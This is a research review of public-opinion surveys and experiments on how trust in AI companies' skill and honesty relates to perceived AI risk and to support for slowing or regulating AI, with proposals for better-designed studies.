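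People who rated the technology as more competent expected more benefit from AI (a coefficient of 0.134, holding the other kinds of trust and AI literacy constant), but they didn't see significantly more or less risk (0.017). People who rated it as more benevolent saw less risk, and this was the strongest link with risk (−0.198). Perceived integrity had no significant link with risk, and people with a more trusting stance saw slightly more risk.

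Ding and colleagues call this pattern "vigilant trust", meaning that people can be open to AI and stay alert to its dangers. They suggest that a highly capable system might seem more autonomous and harder to control, which would offset any reassurance its competence gives. When they ran the analysis separately for the most and least familiar of 11 AI applications, higher competence ratings went with slightly more perceived risk in both cases (0.032 and 0.025), though their discussion mentions only one of these results. The risk questions covered AI in general in both cases, so the difference from the main analysis probably reflects the larger samples, which could include people who were unable to rate every application.

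These results count against the idea that perceived competence generally makes AI seem safer. They only weakly support the idea that it makes AI seem more dangerous, because the coefficients are tiny and the researchers didn't check whether the link was stronger among people who doubted the technology's benevolence. The competence measure was also a single statement, "Automated technological systems are competent", which doesn't mention safety or developers.

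The study measured acceptance of AI, so it doesn't show what its participants thought about regulation. The link with benefits could also affect those views, because someone who expects large benefits from AI may worry that strict rules will delay them, and so want less oversight without thinking AI any safer.

### Good experts, incomplete science

The explanations so far rest on what people think of the developers or the government, but people may also think that nobody knows enough. Sjöberg (2001), in *Limits of Knowledge and the Limited Importance of Trust*, noted that experts often blame public worry about technologies on a lack of trust, although the correlation between trust and perceived risk is only about 0.3. A correlation of that size means that trust accounts for about 9% of the variation in perceived risk.

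Sjöberg argues that people see clear limits to what science and experts know. In his studies, members of the public and politicians believed that technology has many unknown effects, and this belief explained their perceived risk better than trust did. Nuclear waste experts seemed to think that little in their own field was unknown. The idea came partly from interviews after local votes in two Swedish communities, where some residents refused to host a nuclear waste site even though they did not really distrust the industry or its experts.

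The pharmacist can think a drug company's chemists are the best in the world and still want trials of a new medicine, because even they can't be sure of its effects in advance. If she thinks of AI the same way, a higher opinion of the engineers will hardly change how much oversight she wants. This view may partly explain why Americans give AI scientists a low rating for unintended consequences.

Hu and colleagues tested the idea on genetically modified food with a survey of 1,091 Chinese adults. Trust in the science behind the food had a coefficient of −0.364 with perceived risk, compared with −0.072 for trust in the industry. Part of this difference may come from the survey questions. One item measuring trust in the science asked whether the food could have negative side effects that science doesn't yet know about. Anyone who agrees with that already sees some risk, so a strong link with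 perceived risk is to be expected.

A correlation of 0.3 isn't negligible. Sjöberg's work is better evidence that trust leaves much of people's worry unexplained than that trust makes no difference. Zhang and Dafoe found that Americans' trust in the organisations developing and managing AI did not predict their support for developing it, but this result also concerned acceptance.

The definition of competence is also a problem. Someone who admires developers but thinks the science is incomplete considers them better than anyone else at making AI safe. Strictly speaking, though, she doesn't rate them as fully competent, because she thinks nobody can yet do the job reliably.

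### How a study could tell

To separate these explanations, a study would need to ask people about developers' skill at preventing harm and their good faith, then check whether the link between perceived skill and demand for oversight depends on perceived good faith. An experiment would do this better than a survey. Researchers could describe a company's engineers as highly skilled to some participants and as ordinary to others, and independently vary whether the company has been honest about past problems. An experiment on self-driving cars varied competence and integrity in a similar way.

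If describing the company as skilled lowers demand for oversight even when the company has been dishonest, people are probably thinking mostly about accidents. If it lowers demand for oversight of the honest company but raises it for the dishonest one, skill probably makes the company seem more powerful. To confirm either interpretation, the researchers would have to ask separately how likely an accident is and how much damage the company could do on purpose. The Chinese survey combined privacy, job losses, bias and other ethical concerns in a single risk score, so a fall in one worry could have hidden a rise in another.

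The description might also make no difference for either company. That result would fit both the economists' account, in which only conduct matters, and Sjöberg's, in which the limits of knowledge matter. The study would therefore also need to ask participants how much they think is still unknown about AI's effects, and to have them rate the government's skill and honesty on the same scales as the company's. If the unknowns matter most, people who think much is still unknown should want oversight even of a company they consider honest.

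Question wording and format also matter. Sjöberg found that trust and perceived risk look more closely linked when researchers measure both with similar agree-or-disagree statements, so studies should vary the format. Researchers should ask about risks to the respondent as well as to other people, because Sjöberg reports that demand for action on technological risks depends more on the personal risk. Swedes surveyed in 1999 saw the risks of information technology as mainly a problem for others. Researchers should also ask whether the law should require a particular safeguard, such as an independent test before release, and not just whether people accept AI.

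## Do people who trust AI companies want less regulation?

Two large surveys that measured general trust in companies gave seemingly conflicting results on whether people who trust them want less AI regulation. In an American survey from 2023, people who trusted AI companies were less supportive of slowing AI down or banning its most advanced forms. In a survey of seven countries from December 2025, people who trusted technology companies were at least as likely as others to agree that AI requires regulation. Both results could be right, because someone can think AI needs rules without wanting companies to develop it more slowly.

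### Slowing AI down

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Justin Bullock and colleagues analysed 1,099 US adults' answers to a supplement of the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, runs the survey.

Bullock and colleagues measured demand for oversight in two ways, both on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral. Support for slowing AI combines people's views on public campaigns and government regulation to slow its development. Support for bans combines views on banning AI that is smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and the development of sentient AI. The average scores were 4.79 for slowing AI and 4.71 for bans.

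The study measured trust in AI companies with the three-question index, which combines a general rating of the companies with beliefs about their priorities and their control over AI. It also measured trust in government, trust in AI technologies such as chatbots, and perceived risk, which covered human extinction and harm to the respondent, other Americans and future generations. The table gives the standardised coefficients before and after adding perceived risk to the model. Both sets control for demographics, political views and exposure to AI.

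| | Slowing AI | Slowing AI, with risk added | Bans | Bans, with risk added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Perceived risk | | 0.49 | | 0.59 |
| Share of variation explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

People who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowing AI. An otherwise typical person whose trust was one standard deviation above average would score about 4.4 on support instead of 4.8.

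The −0.27 understates the difference between people who trust AI companies and people who don't, because it leaves out whatever that trust has in common with trust in chatbots, and people who trust the companies usually trust chatbots too. Without controls, the correlation between trust in AI companies and support was −0.41 for slowing AI and −0.26 for bans. Based on the −0.41 correlation, someone one standard deviation above average in trust would score about 4.15 on support for slowing AI, still slightly in favor. Someone who gave the most trusting answer to all three questions would score about 3.5, slightly against. These estimates assume a straight-line relationship, but they fit the Quinnipiac totals, which imply that at least about four in ten of the Americans who trust AI companies' leaders want mandatory safety standards.

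Other industries give some reason to expect this pattern. Bullock and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who trusted the fuel industry were less supportive of regulating the supply of petrol.

### How much of this is about competence?

This survey's closest measure of perceived competence is whether respondents trusted an AI's creators to keep control of it. The Sentience Institute reports that 27% did, compared with 23% who trusted AI companies to put safety over profits.

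Americans therefore doubted developers' control of AI almost as much as their motives. This view of developers' skill is much less favorable than AI scientists' competence rating of 3.65 out of 5. But the question sets a very high standard, and a respondent who admires the engineers could still doubt that anyone can promise to control every future version of a technology.

Bullock and colleagues entered only the average of the three answers, so their regression can't show whether the answer about control or the one about profits matters more. Changing either answer from "no" to "yes" raises the index by two points, which is associated with about 0.3 standard deviations less support for slowing AI. The index would have a negative coefficient even if only the answer about profits mattered. The data are public, so a researcher could check by entering the three answers separately.

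The same survey asked people how much they trusted the engineers behind AI systems, separately from the companies. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) found some trust in engineers, and in AI's training data, algorithms and output. The rating of engineers might better reflect perceived competence, but the index includes only the rating of companies.

The Sentience Institute ran the main AIMS survey again in 2024 and 2025 but did not repeat the 2023 supplement, so the 27% figure describes opinion a few months after GPT-4's release and could easily be out of date.

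### Does trust make AI seem safer?

When Bullock and colleagues added perceived risk to their model, the coefficient for trust in companies roughly halved for support for slowing AI and disappeared for support for bans. This is consistent with trust affecting support through perceived risk.

The link between trust and perceived risk can also be estimated from the published coefficients. For slowing AI, trust's coefficient changed by 0.13. This change should equal the link multiplied by risk's own coefficient of 0.49, so the link is about −0.27. For bans, the change was 0.16 and risk's coefficient was 0.59, which also gives about −0.27. People with one standard deviation more trust in AI companies therefore saw about a quarter of a standard deviation less risk, with the other measured factors equal.

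After controlling for perceived risk, greater trust in AI companies was still associated with less support for slowing AI (coefficient −0.14). Bullock and colleagues suggest that people who trust the companies may expect them to regulate themselves well enough. That is plausible, but the survey didn't ask about self-regulation. People who trust the companies may also worry less about problems the risk questions didn't cover, such as job losses.

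None of this proves that trust reduces perceived risk. A frightening article about AI might make someone both want AI slowed down and doubt that its developers can control it. A survey of such people could show the same pattern even if their distrust had no effect on their views about regulation.

The question format may also have inflated the role of perceived risk, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. In Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, 71% agreed with a statement supporting government regulation that slows AI, but 37% agreed with a statement opposing it. The statements about risk and about bans are all worded in the same direction, so people who agree readily would score high on both. The measure of support for slowing AI includes a reversed statement, which offsets some of this effect, and perceived risk did have a smaller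 coefficient there. Bullock and colleagues ran a standard check for bias from measuring everything in one survey and found no sign of a serious problem, though they accept that the check isn't definitive.

### Trusting government and wanting more rules

People who trusted government more were more supportive of slowing AI (coefficient 0.23), but the simple correlation between the two was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero.

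The two figures differ because people who trust government also tend to trust AI companies (a correlation of 0.50) and AI technologies (0.39), and both of those kinds of trust go with less support for slowing AI. Suppose that a woman's trust in government is one standard deviation above average. That alone would put her 0.23 standard deviations above average in support for slowing AI. But on average she would also have 0.50 standard deviations more trust in AI companies and 0.39 more trust in AI technologies, so her expected score is:

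0.23 + (0.50 × −0.27) + (0.39 × −0.37) = 0.23 − 0.14 − 0.14 = −0.05

The opposing tendencies cancel almost exactly. The same calculation for bans gives −0.01, which also matches the simple correlation. So people who trust the government are not more likely than others to want AI slowed. The coefficient is positive only when trust in companies and trust in AI technologies are held constant. Among people with the same levels of both, those who trust the government more want more restrictions.

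This measure of "trust" is largely about government's competence, because two of its three questions ask whether governments have the power to regulate AI and to enforce the rules effectively. When Bullock and colleagues used only the remaining question, which asks directly about trust in governments, the coefficient fell to 0.09 for both slowing AI and bans. Believing that government is able to regulate AI may therefore matter more than trusting it. This would fit the idea that people want oversight partly because they think the overseer is competent.

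The change of measure also changed the coefficients for trust in AI companies, to −0.21 for slowing AI and −0.07 for bans. The coefficient for bans was no longer significant, even in the model without perceived risk. The evidence that trust in companies reduces support for bans is therefore fairly fragile, whereas the link with support for slowing AI held in every version of the analysis.

### Agreeing that AI requires regulation

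A larger and more recent survey found no such link (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*). It covered 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that AI requires regulation. The average was 5.28, and country averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

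Lundgren and Tallberg grouped respondents by whether they had low, neutral or high confidence in technology companies. They then compared the groups, controlling for country, demographics, ideology, knowledge of AI, trust in government and perceived risk.

- The first analysis uses the full 7-point answer. People with high trust scored 0.133 points higher than people with low trust, with a standard error of 0.080. Chance could plausibly produce a difference of this size.
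- The second analysis uses only whether a person agreed at all, meaning a score of 5 or more. The coefficient for high trust was 0.262, with a standard error of 0.116, which does pass the usual 5% test of significance. It means that the odds of agreeing were about 30% higher. If 70% of people with low trust agreed, for example, about 75% of otherwise similar people with high trust would.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude from the first version of the analysis that trust in technology firms has no significant association with support for regulation. According to the key to their table, both coefficients are significant, but the standard errors support their conclusion about the first. If there is a link, it is small and in the opposite direction from the one in the American survey. They did not plan this analysis in advance, so the positive result in the second version needs confirming.

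These coefficients control for perceived risk, so they would not include any effect trust has by making AI seem safer. But even without controls, the correlation between trust in technology companies and support for regulation was only 0.04, not negative.

People who correctly answered all three factual questions about AI, one of which required recognising Anthropic as an AI company, scored 0.26 points higher on support for regulation than people who got at least one wrong.

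### Who should write the rules?

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features of a proposal to find out which ones affect people's choices. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether the rules aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both.

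The purpose of the rules mattered most. People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed for safety rather than innovation. They were 2.9 points less likely to choose it if technology firms rather than the government developed the rules, and 2.9 points more likely if the rules were international.

| Country | Safety instead of innovation (percentage points) | Technology firms instead of government (percentage points) |
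| --- | --- | --- |
| China | +1.3 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| Germany | +21.0 | −5.7 |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | −5.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | −2.8 |
| India | +3.0 (not significant) | −1.6 (not significant) |
| Brazil | +9.3 | +2.6 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | +3.0 (not significant) |

Across all seven countries, people would choose national safety rules from technology firms about 53% of the time, compared with 44% for national innovation rules from government. The preference for government also varied by use of AI, from 4.6 points in policing and 3.4 in warfare to no clear preference in the workplace.

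Respondents with above-average trust in technology companies still slightly preferred government, but less strongly than other respondents did. Trust in companies may therefore have more to do with who people want to write the rules than with whether they want rules at all. Lundgren and Tallberg varied the proposals at random, but not people's trust, so the link between trust and preference is only a correlation. The choices also can't show how many people would prefer no regulation, because every proposal was for some kind of regulation. The ratings offer a little evidence of support for regulation, since even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of 4.

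### Why do the surveys disagree?

Both surveys report plain correlations, which help to locate the disagreement.

| Correlation between | US survey, 2023 | Seven countries, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in companies and perceived risk | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Perceived risk and support for restrictions or regulation | 0.60 (slowing AI), 0.64 (bans) | 0.11 ("requires regulation") |
| Trust in companies and support for restrictions or regulation | −0.41 (slowing AI), −0.26 (bans) | 0.04 ("requires regulation") |

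In both surveys, people who trusted companies saw less risk in AI, by almost the same amount. The results differ mainly because perceived risk strongly predicted support for slowing AI but hardly predicted agreement that AI requires regulation. If trust affects these views through perceived risk, that path would contribute about −0.39 × 0.60 = −0.23 to support for slowing AI, but only −0.37 × 0.11 = −0.04 to agreement that AI requires regulation.

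The wording of the outcome is a natural explanation. Slowing AI appeals mostly to people who are afraid of it, but plenty of optimists, like the pharmacist, want rules too. In the seven-country regression, people who saw AI mainly as an opportunity supported regulation more than people who saw it as neither an opportunity nor a risk. (The neutral group may include people who choose the middle answer to everything.)

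Careless answers are a less convincing explanation. About 39% of respondents in the seven-country survey failed a test of whether they had read a question to the end, and random answers weaken correlations. But Lundgren and Tallberg still found a clear link between trust and perceived risk in the same data, so carelessness probably didn't hide a strong link between trust and support for regulation.

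Differences between countries could also contribute. In the experiment, respondents in China strongly preferred government to technology firms, while those in Brazil slightly preferred the firms, so trusting a technology company may have different political implications in different places. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) describes research from southern Europe and Latin America in which fears of losing jobs to AI were strongest where trust was low. Lundgren and Tallberg don't report how trust related to support for regulation in the United States alone, which would be the fairest comparison with the American survey.

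The timing also differed. The American survey ran from May to July 2023, soon after more than a thousand technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on some AI development. Slowing AI down was in the news, so people's trust in AI companies may have been more closely tied to their views on a slowdown than it was by the end of 2025. It's hard to know without answers to the same question from both years.

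How respondents are recruited can also change results. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) found substantial differences between a nationally representative sample and one from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants. This probably matters less here, because the company Dynata recruited respondents for both surveys, and other firms also recruited for the American one.

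Finally, the surveys measured different kinds of trust. The American index covered trust in AI developers specifically, while the seven-country survey covered only confidence in technology companies, which respondents might have judged by how reliable their phones are. Neither separated competence from good faith, so the results could also depend on which one respondents had in mind.

The best-supported of these explanations is that wanting AI slowed is different from wanting it regulated. A survey could test this by asking the same people whether they want AI slowed and whether they want it regulated.

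### A null result from 2018

Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans to rate their confidence in randomly chosen organisations, such as Google, the US military and the United Nations, and found that this trust did not predict support for developing AI. Average support was very mild, at 0.25 on a scale from −2 to 2, according to the appendix published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. For companies, the coefficients were −0.02 for trust to develop AI and −0.03 for trust to manage it, both indistinguishable from zero.

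This is probably weaker evidence than it seems. The tables have a coefficient for each type of organisation but none for how much people trusted it. The statistics below the tables imply that the model had 79 terms. Three types of organisation, 19 demographic variables and the 57 combinations of the two would account for all of them, so none would measure trust. If those were the terms, the model compared people by which organisations they rated. The researchers assigned these at random, so the coefficients would be close to zero however much trust mattered.

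Even a sound null result would be weak evidence about beliefs in competence, because respondents rated their confidence in organisations to act in the public's best interests. Zhang and Dafoe recommend that future surveys measure competence, transparency and honesty separately.

### Trust in scientists and trust in companies

If people admire AI researchers but distrust their employers, a rating of companies will understate how competent they think developers are. Surveys find that confidence in researchers and companies differs, though not always by much. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 50% had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI, compared with 44% for technology companies. The Centre for the Governance of AI gives average scores of 1.56 and 1.44 on a scale from 0 to 3. Facebook scored 0.85, which was much further below technology companies in general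 than those companies were below university researchers.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) asked Americans who should determine the development of expert-level and superhuman AI. Technology companies that develop AI ranked fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. University researchers were also among the sources people trusted for guidance on AI safety, although one in five respondents trusted nobody.

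Most people probably don't think universities know more than AI companies about building advanced AI. They may prefer university researchers because they expect them to be more independent, in which case the preference is evidence about perceived good faith. These rankings don't show whether people who trust AI researchers want less regulation than people who don't. To find out, a survey would need to ask separately about company researchers and company leaders, because people who trust university scientists may see them as able to check a company's work.

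## Does skill reassure people who doubt the motives?

The pharmacist might think that a company's engineers are excellent and its executives are dishonest. Surveys of general trust can't show whether her good opinion of the engineers would reassure her. Psychologists have come closer to an answer by measuring or varying skill and motives separately, mostly in studies of hazards other than AI. An adviser's skill seems to earn some trust from people who don't share the adviser's values, but there is much less evidence about people who suspect an organisation of lying.

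### Accurate advisers with opposite values

Twyman and colleagues asked 152 students at University College London to estimate the annual risk of dying from activities such as hang-gliding, mining, rail travel and taking heroin. For each activity, students saw one estimate from an adviser at a government agency and another from an adviser at a consumer organisation. One adviser's errors had a standard deviation of 5% of the true figure, and the other's 20%. For the first 16 activities, students were shown the true figure after each answer, so they could work out which adviser was better. They then judged 16 more without this feedback.

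Before the task, the students said whether they agreed with five statements, such as "money matters more than most things". One adviser's profile matched all five of the student's answers, and the other's contradicted all five. The accurate adviser was the like-minded one for some students and the one with opposite values for others.

Twyman and colleagues measured stated trust, which was how much students said they trusted each type of adviser, and revealed trust, which was how closely students' estimates followed each adviser's. They turned both into a score for the more accurate adviser, where 0.5 means equal trust in the two advisers and about 0.67 means twice as much trust in the more accurate one. When the government agency was more accurate, it scored 0.57 for stated trust and 0.61 for revealed trust. When the consumer organisation was more accurate, it scored 0.55 and 0.58. Shared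 values also increased trust on both measures.

Students therefore relied on the accurate adviser more than their ratings implied. This could mean that surveys understate how much people respond to skill. But the ratings were based on fewer answers and on students' memory of the task, so they may just have been noisier.

Twyman and colleagues conclude that accuracy and shared values worked independently, which would mean that accuracy helps an adviser equally whatever their values. Their analysis doesn't establish this, because each student compared an accurate adviser with an inaccurate one who had the opposite values. If accuracy earns any adviser 2 points of trust and shared values earn 1, the accurate adviser leads by 3 points when like-minded (3 against 0) and by 1 point when not (2 against 1). The leads are the same if accuracy earns 3 points for a like-minded adviser but only 1 for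 an adviser with opposite values, and shared values earn nothing on their own. The relative scores could therefore be identical whether or not accuracy helps both kinds of adviser equally.

The results suggest that skill can earn some trust despite a difference in values. The averages that Twyman and colleagues chart all lie between 0.50 and 0.66, so students seem to have trusted an accurate adviser who disagreed with them about everything at least as much as an inaccurate one who agreed.

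The students had good reason to rely on skill, though, because they saw proof of the advisers' accuracy and had no particular reason to think that either adviser would gain by misleading them. The pharmacist can't check an AI company's safety claims in the same way, and she might suspect it of hiding bad results to protect its profits.

### Experienced organisations and dishonest ones

Terwel, Harinck and colleagues (2009) studied dishonesty more directly in two experiments on carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide from power plants and buries it underground. The journal version is *Competence-Based and Integrity-Based Trust as Predictors of Acceptance*, and the full results are in Terwel's doctoral thesis, *Origins and consequences of public trust* (2009).

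Students at Leiden University read about a real but anonymous "Organization A" involved in decisions about the technology. In one experiment, 73 students read that the organisation had either a lot of knowledge and experience of carbon dioxide issues or little. In the other, 75 students read that it was either honest and open or dishonest and often misleading. Each student also read that the organisation supported or opposed the technology. The table gives students' average acceptance of the technology on a scale from 1 to 7.

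| Description of the organisation | It supports the technology | It opposes the technology | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledgeable and experienced | 4.71 | 3.28 | 1.43 |
| Limited knowledge and experience | 4.25 | 4.60 | −0.35 (not significant) |
| Honest and open | 4.78 | 4.11 | 0.67 (not significant) |
| Dishonest and often misleading | 3.59 | 4.72 | −1.13 |

Students followed the position of a knowledgeable organisation and took little notice of an inexperienced one. They moved away from the position of a dishonest organisation, so they liked the technology less when that organisation supported it. Terwel and colleagues had predicted this pattern from research on how people judge each other. That research found that good performance counts for more than bad in judgments of ability, but bad behaviour counts for more than good in judgments of integrity.

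The results for supporters are the most relevant to AI companies, which usually promote their own technology. A supporter's knowledge and experience raised acceptance by 0.46 points (from 4.25 to 4.71), and its honesty raised acceptance by 1.19 (from 3.59 to 4.78). With about 18 people in each group, chance could easily explain the first difference but probably not the second.

However, the dishonest organisation was described more harshly than the less competent one. It had often misled people, and a journalism board had named it among the least reliable organisations, while the less competent one merely had limited knowledge. A company with a record of serious engineering failures might have lost as much support as the dishonest one did.

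Skill made the biggest difference when the organisation opposed the technology. Compared with an inexperienced opponent, a knowledgeable one lowered acceptance by 1.32 points and raised perceived risk from 4.52 to 5.12. A knowledgeable supporter changed perceived risk less, lowering it from 4.59 to 4.22. This matters for AI because some developers promote their products and also warn that AI could be very dangerous. If people take warnings more seriously from someone they consider an expert, a higher opinion of developers' skill could make the public more worried.

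Neither experiment shows whether skill reassures people who doubt an organisation's motives, because each student read about either its knowledge or its honesty, never both. The experiments also measured acceptance, which in the competence experiment depended on expected benefits and had no significant link with perceived risk. In the American survey on AI, perceived risk strongly predicted support for slowing AI down, so skill might affect demand for oversight quite differently from acceptance.

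### Companies and environmental groups

Because Organization A was anonymous, these experiments can't show whether people respond differently to companies and environmental groups. Terwel also reports an internet survey in which members of the public each rated one of six organisations, three industrial and three environmental. People trusted the environmental groups more, and their beliefs about the organisations' motives accounted for the difference. They thought the environmental groups cared about things like public health, while the companies cared about profit and image. They rated the two types of organisation as equally competent, so competence could not explain why they trusted companies less.

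A related experiment with 78 students measured both competence and honesty (Terwel, Harinck and colleagues, 2009, *Just say what they expect you to say*). Students read an environmental or an economic argument for carbon capture from either industrial organisations or environmental groups. Environmental groups seemed more honest when they gave an environmental argument (4.64 out of 7) than an economic one (3.75). Companies scored lower with the environmental argument (3.03) than with the economic one (3.58), though this difference was not statistically significant. A company that talks about the public good may therefore gain less credit than it hopes for.

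Trust in the organisations correlated at 0.76 with perceived honesty and 0.34 with perceived competence. Honesty and competence correlated at only 0.17 with each other, so the students didn't treat them as the same thing. These three correlations give standardised coefficients for predicting trust of about 0.72 for honesty and 0.22 for competence. Among students with the same opinion of an organisation's honesty, those who thought it more competent still tended to trust it more, but competence mattered less than a third as much as honesty.

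The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because one trust question was whether the argument was trustworthy, which is close to whether it was honest. The correlations also combine companies with environmental groups, and they don't show whether competence mattered less to students who thought an organisation dishonest.

Students who thought an organisation had economic motives tended to rate it as more competent (0.32) and less concerned about the public's well-being (−0.24). This resembles the "competent but cold" stereotype, and many people may see AI companies this way.

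In *Trusting autonomous vehicles as moral agents improves related policy support*, a survey about self-driving cars, the manufacturer's perceived competence predicted whether people intended to use the cars, but its perceived integrity did not. People may care more about skill when deciding whether to use a product than when deciding whether to trust a company's arguments.

### Do shared values change how people judge skill?

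Skill might also fail to reassure people because they judge companies they dislike to be less skilled. Suppose an AI company announces that it found a dangerous fault in a model shortly before release. Someone who thinks the company shares her values might take this as a sign of careful testing, while someone who distrusts the company might conclude that its engineers are incompetent.

As part of the Swiss trust and confidence model, Earle and Siegrist (2008) argue in *On the Relation Between Trust and Fairness in Environmental Risk Management* that how people see an organisation's values shapes how they judge its performance. They argue that even a fair process can't give people confidence in an organisation they distrust.

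The evidence comes from questionnaires mailed to residents of Washington State and German-speaking Switzerland. The questionnaires described a risk and varied in whether the decision process was fair and whether the resulting policy increased or minimised controls. Among the Americans, a fair process had moderate effects on trust when the issue was not morally important to people. When it was, a fair process had no effect, and trust depended on the policy itself. The main findings were the same in Switzerland.

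Fair procedures and technical skill are different, but Earle and Siegrist treat both as evidence about performance. If they are right, proof of developers' skill might do little to reassure people who see AI as a moral issue. The experiment didn't test this.

Surveys offer some further support. In the 2003 Swiss survey on electromagnetic fields, past performance was only weakly linked to confidence, while trust in the manager's motives was directly linked to it. The researchers suspected that people knew too little about the hazard to judge performance, so they relied on their opinion of the motives. A follow-up in 2006 compared a familiar risk with an unfamiliar one. Twyman and colleagues report that past performance had a stronger link with confidence for the familiar risk. For the unfamiliar risk, confidence was only weakly linked to cooperation, so believing that the managers were competent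 made relatively little difference to what people would accept. The same might be true of advanced AI, but the weak links in the two surveys were between different factors, so neither survey is a firm basis for a prediction.

In *Trust in Risk Management*, Earle (2010) reviewed the research and concluded that most studies were at least partly consistent with a distinction between trust based on a relationship and confidence based on evidence. Confidence, as he defines it, can come from an organisation's past behaviour or from constraints on its future behaviour. Someone may be confident that an AI company will prevent accidents because she assumes the law forces it to, and she could easily want more oversight if she learned no such law existed.

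In his critical review, Siegrist concludes that the importance of trust varies by hazard and by group of respondents. He argues that researchers should ask which form of trust people rely on in a given situation, not only whether trust matters. Applying the coefficients for carbon capture to AI would therefore be a mistake.

### When ratings of skill and honesty move together

In many surveys, people who think well of an organisation rate it highly on everything. In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) note that trust in ability and trust in morality are so strongly correlated in this research that any differences between their effects are marginal. Siegrist's comment in *Risk Analysis*, *Trust and Confidence* (2010), also addresses the difficulty of telling the two apart.

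When ratings of skill and honesty are strongly correlated, few people rate one high and the other low, which makes their effects hard to separate. If both ratings follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.17, as in the experiment with 78 students, about 22% of people will give an above-average rating for skill and a below-average rating for honesty. If the correlation is 0.9, only about 7% will. The estimate of each effect also becomes much less precise, as if the researcher had surveyed about a fifth as many people.

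The gap between AI scientists' average ratings for competence and trustworthiness doesn't solve this problem. If every respondent had rated the scientists exactly 0.68 points higher on competence than on trustworthiness, the two ratings would be perfectly correlated.

Other evidence suggests that people do distinguish skill from motives. The researcher Daniel Metlay tested seven possible components of trust in institutions, including openness, fairness and honesty. Terwel reports that six of them formed a single cluster and competence formed another. So respondents probably don't distinguish much between a company's openness and its fairness, but they may well judge its skill separately. Researchers should publish the correlation between belief in AI companies' skill and trust in their motives before concluding which matters more.

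### Does trust matter more when people know little?

AI is hard to understand, so people might rely on their opinion of its developers instead of judging the technology themselves. Siegrist and Cvetkovich's influential 2000 study supports this idea. They asked 90 students about 25 hazards and found that confidence in the authorities was related to perceived risks and benefits only for hazards the students felt they knew little about.

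Pauer and colleagues describe mixed results from later tests. Three studies of student loans and pollution found a similar pattern in support for policies. A study of COVID-19 found the pattern in compliance with safety measures but not in panic behaviour. Three more studies, on COVID-19, meat and climate change, didn't find it.

Each of these later studies asked about only one hazard, so Pauer and colleagues repeated the original study on a much larger scale. They registered their main analysis in advance and asked 1,070 people about 33 hazards. Most were students in Germany and the Netherlands, and the rest were Americans recruited online.

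The result was the opposite of the original finding. The coefficient between confidence in the authorities and perceived risk was −0.15 among people who felt they knew little about a hazard and −0.18 among those who felt they knew a lot. The difference is statistically significant but tiny. For perceived benefits, self-rated knowledge made no significant difference.

This is strong evidence against the original claim as a general rule. The first result may have been a chance finding from a small sample, or people may rely on authorities differently now that they can look up risks online. Tang and colleagues still say in their 2026 review that trust becomes especially important where knowledge is limited, but the best test so far doesn't support that when knowledge is measured by how much people think they know.

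Pauer and colleagues also looked at personal control, in an analysis they had not fully planned. Confidence in the authorities was slightly more closely related to perceived risk among people who felt they had little control over a hazard (−0.13) than among those who felt they had more (−0.10). This could be relevant to AI, because most people have little control over how companies build it. But the 33 hazards did not include AI, and the question was about the authorities that regulate each hazard. Some of the same researchers had earlier found this kind of difference for trust in authorities but not for trust in industry.

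### A clean test for AI developers

The cleanest test would be an experiment that describes an AI company as skilled or unskilled and as honest or dishonest, in all four combinations. The carbon capture studies suggest some further requirements.

- **Separate checks.** Researchers should confirm that the description of skill changes ratings of skill and leaves ratings of honesty alone. Terwel and colleagues checked only that each description changed overall trust.
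- **Equally strong descriptions.** A mild weakness in skill should not compete with a serious record of deceit.
- **A fixed position on AI.** Participants should know whether the company is promoting its technology or warning about it, because a skilled company's position can move people in either direction.

The description of skill given to participants should also be about preventing harm. White and Johnson (2010), in *The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers*, distinguish between a manager's ability to tell safe situations from dangerous ones and its tendency to assume danger when unsure. An AI company could have engineers who are very good at spotting dangerous behaviour in a model but managers who release the model whenever the evidence is unclear. Participants told only that the company is "competent" would have to guess which of these the word refers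 to.

If skill lowers demand for oversight of an honest company by 0.2 standard deviations and makes no difference for a dishonest one, the experiment would need about 3,100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that contrast. That is roughly 780 for each of the four descriptions, whereas Terwel and colleagues had about 18 for each.

None of these studies meets the conditions for AI developers. Ding and colleagues measured competence and benevolence separately, but they asked about automated systems and didn't vary either belief. The experiment on self-driving cars varied both beliefs, but they were about car makers.

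## Do people want less law when companies seem to be handling the problem?

Few people will read a description of an AI company's skill or honesty like the ones in these experiments. They are more likely to hear that a company has done something about safety, such as delaying a model to test it or signing a pledge alongside its rivals. The pharmacist might take this as a sign of effort and also of ability, because the company seems to know how to find dangerous faults. She might then see less need for a law.

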